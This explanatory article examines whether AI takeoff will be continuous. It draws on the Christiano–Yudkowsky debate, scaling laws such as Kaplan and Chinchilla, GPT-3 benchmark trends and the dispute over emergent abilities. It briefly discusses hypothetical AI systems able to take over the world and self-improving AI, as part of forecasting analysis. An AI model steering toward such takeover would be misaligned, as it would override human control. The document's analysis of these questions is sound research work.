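# Scaling laws and emergent abilities as evidence on continuous AI takeoff

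## What continuous takeoff claims and what could count as evidence (2018–2021)

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether it will be continuous, meaning that each stage of AI capability is only slightly stronger than the one before. The rival view is that some step will take AI from unimportant to overwhelming more or less at once. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this in 2008 with little data. Since 2020 both camps have had a good deal of data, because there are detailed records of how large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict how a text continues, have improved.

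Whether takeoff is continuous matters in practice largely because it affects how much warning people would get. If it is continuous, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to react. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that if takeoff is sudden, all the safety work has to be ready beforehand, without any trial and error on the dangerous systems themselves.

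### Christiano's argument and his test

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, set out the version of the continuous view that later writers have mostly argued with. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. He adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. He concludes that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, which will therefore arrive in a world that is already strange. He expects profit to motivate people to build the weaker system first. If someone can raise a given sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained a system that merely transformed the world, and profited in the meantime.

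To make the claim checkable, Christiano framed it as a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At present it doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent, so the test is whether the economy spends time growing at the intermediate rate before it reaches the extreme one. Christiano was not certain that it would, and Astral Codex Ten put his probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

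Christiano called his own view "slow takeoff", a name that has caused confusion ever since. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" scenario can take just a few years. A post on the forum LessWrong titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticised the name for this reason. "Continuous" is the better word, because progress can be smooth and still very fast.

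A calculation in the discussion of another LessWrong post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how steep a continuous takeoff could be. It assumes that AI can do any work a human can and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes total output from 200 to 400 percent. Over the preceding four years, AI output rises from about 1 to 100 percent of human output, and the total from roughly 101 to 200 percent. That is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete it. Christiano's test therefore counts this takeoff as continuous, even though AI output grows from about 1 to 300 percent of human output in five years.

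### Smooth inputs and sudden results

Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay on 14 September 2021 and argued with him over chat the same night. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the fullest statement of the opposing case. Yudkowsky is willing to grant that every powerful system will have a precursor, but he thinks this does not weaken his case. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly 80 percent slower. He rejects the inference from technology to cognition to impact, which assumes that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have at least 10 percent of the effect.

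In his nuclear example, an atom that splits in a pile releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes, so after *n* generations the reaction has changed in size by a factor of *k* to the power *n*. Over ten thousand generations, a reaction with *k* = 0.999 shrinks to about one part in 22,000, while one with *k* = 1.001, a fifth of one percent higher, grows by a factor of about 22,000. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it, and Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days as easily as five years.

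The arithmetic refutes any general rule that small changes in a cause produce small changes in its effect. It doesn't show whether AI research is near a threshold where that rule fails, and on this question Christiano had a substantive answer. He argued that human researchers already improve AI at a pace we can estimate, and that AI's contribution adds to theirs and should overtake it when AI is about as fast as they are. The first doubling of progress driven by AI itself would then take about a year, the next perhaps six months, and the next three. Growth would eventually run away, but without a jump at any point. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what "as fast as the humans" referred to, or what to put on the vertical axis of such a graph.

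The other main example is the chimpanzee, which has at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech", in Yudkowsky's phrase, but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the planet. Christiano had argued in 2018 that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so those abilities could stay undeveloped until a small change released them. Progress tends to be smooth on whatever a process optimises for, but can be abrupt on other measures. Companies optimise AI for usefulness, so its usefulness should rise smoothly. Astral Codex Ten compared the chimpanzee to a firm that forgot to set up a sales department and whose sales jump when it opens one, though few firms make that mistake.

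Yudkowsky thought this reply explained away the only known case of general intelligence. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to an ape's brain produced competence across a vast range of tasks, from making flint axes to building nuclear plants. So designs with that property exist, and AI developers might find one. He conceded that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, is somewhat more gradual than evolution was. The chimpanzee case is therefore better evidence that a jump is possible than that one should be expected. Christiano offers an explanation of why the human case was unusual, but Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't include an actual curve relating investment to results.

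By 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano could also point to working systems. Yudkowsky said Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano answered that such models "get better continuously as you scale them up" and that the first demonstration was nearly useless. In his view, the size of any discontinuity depends on when people build the first version of a technology, which is usually somewhat before it would be a very big deal.

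### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures how sudden an advance is by converting it into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers noted every discontinuity above ten years and counted those above a hundred as large.

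AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from ship size to superconductors. It lists ten events that clearly broke from an established trend by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, were equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. By contrast, the rating of the best chess program shows no jump above ten years between 1984 and 2018. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their count as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

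The measured size of a jump depends on which curve one fits to past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following the steeper, accelerating curve that fits the naval data better. Measuring jumps in years of progress also suits slow-moving fields better than fast ones. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold increase, so AI could gain three or four years' progress overnight, with serious consequences, and still fall below the ten-year threshold.

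One of the ten cases looks very much like what Yudkowsky has in mind. Aeroplanes gained speed and range step by step from 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When one did in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI Impacts attributes the jump to this range threshold, which kept years of ordinary improvement in speed from showing up in the record until then. Someone tracking range and speed separately might have predicted the jump.

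Yudkowsky's favourite examples often involve something going from none to some. The AI Impacts measure excludes such cases because any increase from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defends this exclusion by arguing that if a new invention matters, some broader quantity that people were already measuring, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too. It also notes that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one from outside.

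### How language models improve

The curves at the centre of the later dispute are described in terms of tokens, parameters, loss and perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts them gradually to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a chance of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 20, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect guessing among.

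Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, such as arithmetic or translation questions, with a scoring rule.

A power law relates two quantities so that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with both axes marked in powers of ten. A scaling law is a formula, often a power law, that researchers fit to the losses of smaller models and use to predict the loss of larger ones.

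### From a curve to a takeoff

Drawing a conclusion about takeoff from such a line requires connecting compute to loss, loss to ability, ability to effects on the world, and compute to calendar time. A follow-up conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman, who broadly sided with Christiano, shows where the two sides disagree.

The two sides disagreed least about how loss changes with compute, at least for the near future. Shulman said that the scaling laws had held over eight or nine factors of ten, so he was confident that they would hold for the next couple, but not for ten more. When asked what would persuade him of Yudkowsky's view, he named huge kinks in the loss curves for programming or competition mathematics, caused by a single discovery rather than by more compute. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his own view, but he would not predict them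 for the next three years.

They disagree more sharply about how loss translates into ability. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if benchmark results had stayed on trend while the next model seemed hardly smarter in conversation. Shulman replied that human judgments of how much sense a model makes had tracked the measurements well, and he expected that to continue. Ability could also jump while loss barely changes, because loss is an average. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, a model could go from a loss of 5 on those tokens to almost none, and its overall loss would fall by only 0.00005.

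They disagree outright about AI's effects on the world. Yudkowsky expects regulation and institutional inertia to keep AI from showing up in economic output statistics until it is strong enough to bypass those barriers. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval is the bottleneck. Shulman responded by listing lightly regulated sectors, including warehouses, software and much of manufacturing. If Yudkowsky is right, Christiano's output test could fail even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly.

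Scaling curves plot performance against compute rather than time, so if developers raise their spending a hundredfold in one year, progress that is smooth in compute will be abrupt in time. Christiano gave a similar explanation for the sudden success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. He said a large laboratory had entered a field of lone programmers, producing a jump worth a few years of progress. He expects AI to attract too much investment for that to happen late in its development, and he told Yudkowsky that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky doubts that the investment will go to the right projects, noting that the Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of what the world was spending on travelling machines.

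Yudkowsky's view is compatible with business as usual until shortly before the end, so the two struggled to find anything to bet on, though they eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. They already had one large result to argue over, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3.

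## Smooth loss curves and the dispute over GPT-3 (2020–2022)

A few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, its researchers measured how a language model's loss depends on scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most were transformers, like GPT-3. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the training compute, as long as the other two factors were not limiting performance.

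| Quantity increased tenfold | Exponent | Effect on loss | Range of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 16% lower | about a millionfold |
| Training text | −0.095 | 20% lower | more than a hundredfold |
| Training compute, spent as efficiently as possible | −0.050 | 11% lower | about a hundred-millionfold |

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. Ten times the compute should lower the loss to 3.00 × 10^−0.05, or 2.67, which cuts perplexity from about 20 to about 14.5. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss to 2.38. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

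A transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. One with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older type, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but they knew one had to come, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so loss cannot reach zero. They also found that their compute law and data law contradict each other if extended far enough. The two lines cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten (a petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, used about 3,600 petaflop-days, already close to where its makers expected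 the formulas to fail.

### A better recipe moves the curve

The scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, which had 175 to 530 billion parameters but were each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

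Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and reached different advice: size and text should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens with the formula *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, which with their fitted values becomes

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

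The constant 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have on this text. The next term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss from limited training text. To test their advice, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute. The table gives rounded results from applying the formula to four models as though all had been trained on DeepMind's data.

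| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

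Tripling GPT-3's size barely reduced the loss, because most of the avoidable loss came from too little training text. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly higher than Chinchilla's.

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0. Forecasters had expected the best score to rise from 57.1 percent in June 2022 to 63.4 percent in June 2023, so the 7.6-point gain was more than a year's expected progress, with about the same compute. Scores rose in 51 subjects and fell in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, so the new balance of model size and training text may not explain all of the gain.

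As a rough estimate from the formula, a developer who started from Gopher and kept to the 2020 advice would have needed nearly eight times Gopher's compute to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 as methods improved. An eightfold saving is three halvings, or about two years of such progress. Their 90 percent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, so the saving could represent anywhere from six months to more than five years of progress.

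A loss curve is smooth for a fixed training recipe, but a developer who finds a better recipe moves to a lower curve at once. Whether overall progress is continuous depends on the size and frequency of these improvements, which a single curve doesn't show.

### Corrections to the formulas

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the conflict with the 2020 results partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their runs and read off losses along the way. Partway through a run the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been at the end of a run planned to be that short. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to a difference in how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left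 out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. These parameters are a negligible part of a large model but can be a big part of a small one.

The Chinchilla formula also has problems. For a model with 67 billion parameters, it gives an optimum of 4.1 trillion training tokens, but a more direct reading of the training curves gives 1.5 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputed the reported confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. The exact losses in the table are therefore not very reliable. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher is more certain, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla and measured it.

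Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curvature, so their smallest and largest models gave different projections. Slopes can also differ between experimental regimes, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models.

### GPT-3's scores plotted against its loss

Smooth loss curves are evidence for a continuous takeoff mainly if abilities improve smoothly as loss falls. Lukas Finnveden checked this in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and tested each on dozens of benchmarks, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, and plotted them against the logarithm of each model's loss.

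Most categories rose along roughly straight lines, at similar rates. Arithmetic and word scrambling, in which the model puts shuffled letters back in order, stayed flat through the smaller models and then climbed very fast. The other exception was ANLI, a test in which the model judges whether a statement is consistent with a short text. Its makers had people write questions to fool a language model, trained a new model on those questions, and repeated the process. Only the largest GPT-3 began to make progress on ANLI.

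OpenAI's graph of average scores bends sharply upwards at the end, and Finnveden found that much of this bend came from how the scores were averaged. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, while a typical category had about 4.5, so the late surge in arithmetic scores pulled up the average. When he weighted each category equally, the bend became much gentler.

He concluded that GPT-3 was in line with what the smaller models predicted. He suspected that arithmetic and scrambling are narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick. If most of AI's value lies in doing many different tasks well, scaling alone is less likely to produce a big surprise. He added that new algorithms or a sudden rise in spending could still cause sudden progress, and that GPT-3 was arguably an example of such a rise in spending.

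Later models supported the main finding. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and commenters read it as a continuation of the trend. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* tested the method more formally by using smaller models to predict the withheld results of larger ones. Across a tenfold increase in scale, the predictions of overall scores on two large benchmark collections were off by 6 percentage points on average. But when the smaller models all score near chance, as they did on arithmetic, their results are little help in predicting when a steep rise will begin.

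Chinchilla moved two kinds of forecast in opposite directions. Finnveden pointed out that anyone extrapolating benchmark scores should now expect them to rise sooner. But some forecasters expected transformative AI once models had about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and they should now expect it later, because a model of that size would need far more text. When he reran one such forecast, the median compute requirement rose roughly 300-fold.

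### The argument in 2021

In the comments on the transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that GPT-3 felt much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, supported him with a graph of results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that researchers have long used to test language models. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by about one or two years of ordinary progress. Barnett called it a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one, and thought that OpenAI had seen a chance to spend heavily on compute before anyone else did.

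Gwern Branwen, who had written a long essay on scaling, answered that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. He argued that no one could tell from scores in bits per character, a measure closely related to loss, that a model would be a toy at 0.95, largely useless at 0.90 and useful at 0.80. He imagined asking someone who forecasts AI by extending the trend line at what score a model could break into computers, which ability would come next, and how much money a further improvement of 0.01 would earn. The forecaster could keep extending the line but could not answer any of these questions.

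Branwen believed the overall curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate improvements, each with its own plateau and breakthrough. If those breakthroughs are spread over a wide range of compute, the curve will look smooth even if each one is abrupt. Kaplan and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 2020, writing that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

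Yudkowsky took up Branwen's argument and called the gradualist case a shell game. In his account, abilities do "weird jumpy things", someone points to a smooth line underneath, and the audience is told to expect gradual progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought there might be plenty of smooth lines even as the world ended, but they would help only someone who knew which points on them mattered. Nobody has watched other planets go through the process to learn which points those are. As a precedent he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who correctly forecast how much computing power a $10 million supercomputer would have in about 2010, though nobody could work out from this when AGI would arrive.

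Christiano said he was happy to predict things people care about, including benchmark scores, the jobs AI does and what customers pay for them, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Barnett challenged Yudkowsky to name a jump that would show up well before the end of the world and to bet on it. Barnett also rejected the idea that perplexity is unrelated to everything else. He cited Google research on chatbots, in which human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were increased almost linearly as perplexity fell. He granted that arithmetic might be an exception, but expected such cases to be rare.

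Revenue was another disputed example. One commenter observed that general-purpose language models had earned roughly nothing until GPT-3, and that nobody could have predicted from the perplexity graph where that would change. Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some, and that he expected smooth growth from then on. His reply is fair for revenue, since the first sale of most products changes little, but it would not apply to an ability that is dangerous as soon as it appears.

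Another commenter made perhaps the most useful point in the thread, that GPT-3's progress was smooth in compute but abrupt in time. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and arithmetic performance went from almost nothing to halfway up its curve between the two releases. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, but the public saw them at the same time as the largest one, so they gave people outside the company no advance warning. Continuity gives people time to prepare only if someone builds the intermediate systems early enough and pays attention to them.

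### Domains other than text

Even a scaling law that held perfectly for text might not hold for other kinds of data. Kaplan and colleagues said they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language. Some commenters on LessWrong later used this to object to the whole argument. They reasoned that if the smoothness comes from the data, a system that learns from other data, such as its own experience of games or mathematical proofs, could improve along a very different curve.

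Some evidence suggests that scaling laws are not specific to English prose. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code and again found that size and data should grow almost equally. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, cite earlier work that also found power laws in image and speech recognition, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Power laws therefore appear in other domains, but their exponents vary a lot. With an exponent of −0.35, a tenfold increase cuts the error by more than half, rather than by 11 percent. All of these systems learned from fixed datasets that people had gathered, so they do not test the objection where it is strongest, for systems that generate their own experience.

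### What GPT-3 could show

An observation favours one view over another only if that view made it more likely beforehand, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had published a prediction of GPT-3. Yudkowsky himself complained to Christiano that being unsurprised in retrospect was not enough. He gave more credit to Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, who he said had clearly predicted GPT-3. Christiano was well placed to make such a forecast, since Kaplan and colleagues thank him for discussions and comments on their drafts.

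Still, the result was more likely on Christiano's view than on Yudkowsky's. Christiano extrapolates trends unless there is a good reason not to, while Yudkowsky says that a trend might stay on course or might break. Loss and most benchmark scores stayed on course through a hundredfold increase in size. Yudkowsky concedes something similar in Ngo and Yudkowsky, a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, where he calls GPT-3 some evidence for Amodei's viewpoint, which he regards as close to Christiano's. "Some" seems right, because the result counts most heavily against people who expected scaling to stop working, and Yudkowsky was not committed to that.

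Arithmetic shows that an ability can rise steeply while loss declines smoothly, but Barnett had already allowed for this. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's side than it first appears, because his argument requires such rises to be common among the abilities that matter most. One narrow skill among 11 categories cannot establish that.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the claim that loss falls as a power law is easy to test but uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss only for its connection to ability. The claim that new abilities will appear unpredictably is interesting, they argue, but it cannot be proven wrong unless someone specifies which abilities will appear and when. The first criticism applies to gradualists who rely on perplexity, and the second to Branwen and Yudkowsky. A forecast of GPT-3's arithmetic score, based on the smaller models and made before anyone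 had tested the largest, would have tested both sides' views, but nobody in the thread could cite one.

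## Emergent abilities and the argument that the choice of metric creates them (from 2022)

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic from published results. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Scores stay near chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance.

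The main examples come from GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and LaMDA, a Google model built for conversation. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA did so until compute reached 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU's exam questions, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers had suspected that GPT-3's design caused the failure, but PaLM, with a similar design and about eight times the compute, scored above chance.

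The threshold for an ability can differ between model families. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters scored near chance, a PaLM model with only 62 billion scored above chance, possibly because Google had trained it on better data.

Some readers immediately connected the paper to takeoff. The LessWrong user aog, who had argued against the idea that AI will suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence, wrote that the paper was "strong evidence that language models often have surprising jumps in capabilities" but did not resolve that debate. The post listed the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano as related reading.

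Wei and colleagues had also identified the main objection to this reading, which is that a score that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady progress. On six tasks, they measured the models' loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tasks and because they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

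### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a general argument. Suppose an answer is *k* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the test counts only perfect answers, the model's score is about *p*^*k*. If the test counts mistakes instead, the expected number is about *k*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For an answer of ten tokens:

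| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Expected mistakes | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Small test sets make the rise look even more sudden. A model that gets half the tokens right will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero.

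Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only perfect answers counted, performance on longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many digits would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models gave perfect answers more often than chance, and scores fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. Four models are few for judging smoothness, especially since the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

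*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer consists of three independent digits, the formula gives per-digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 percent, which rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size.

But the formula doesn't explain why the digits improve so quickly. Since *p*^*k* equals *e* to the power of −*k* times the loss per token, raising the share of perfect answers from 10 to 90 percent requires a 22-fold fall in that loss, whatever the answer's length. Loss on general text falls by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 22-fold fall would take 27 such increases. GPT-3 made most of its improvement in three-digit addition over roughly one tenfold increase. Scoring whole answers makes the improvement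 look more sudden than it is, but the models were still learning arithmetic far faster than they were improving on general text.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and found that at most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In Wei's hand-made list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the BIG-Bench cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. It would help to know how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. More direct evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

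They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by scoring a network as correct only if it classified several in a row correctly.

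These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but they don't show that a metric produced every jump on Wei's list. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Replies

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answered that people often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use to them even though it is close. He also pointed to a task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself has a large kink.

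In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, agreed that some jumps still appear with continuous metrics, and that jumps also occur on tasks that take only one step, where the formula for long answers cannot explain them.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, particularly those that need reasoning, are a series of such hurdles, and one failure can ruin the attempt. Barak relates this to grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much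 later, and suddenly, learns the general rule. In a similar experiment he ran, error fell abruptly while the relevant connections inside the network strengthened gradually. But researchers can follow this gradual progress only if they know which connections to measure, and Barak notes that people often can't break a task into predictable parts until someone has solved it.

So if researchers find a smooth metric only afterwards, they can't use it to predict when a model will become useful. Wei said such a metric would be very significant if it could predict exact-match scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this.

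### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a partial answer. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and the forecast was very accurate. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It recorded these forecasts before training finished.

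For the programming forecast, OpenAI used the average logarithm of the success rate. This measure distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts from one that solves it once in a hundred, although both would look like failures on an ordinary test. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

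But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally. It can therefore predict how fast a weak ability will grow, but not when an ability will appear if small models show no measurable sign of it. OpenAI also reported a result that was hard to predict. Earlier models had got worse with scale on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

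Another approach was to look for the loss at which an ability appears. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually rather than jumping.

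On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous metrics. They also found that a model can improve its Brier score a lot just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Lower scores are better, and a model that confidently picks one of four options at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option a 25 percent chance gets 0.75. This effect may account for some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

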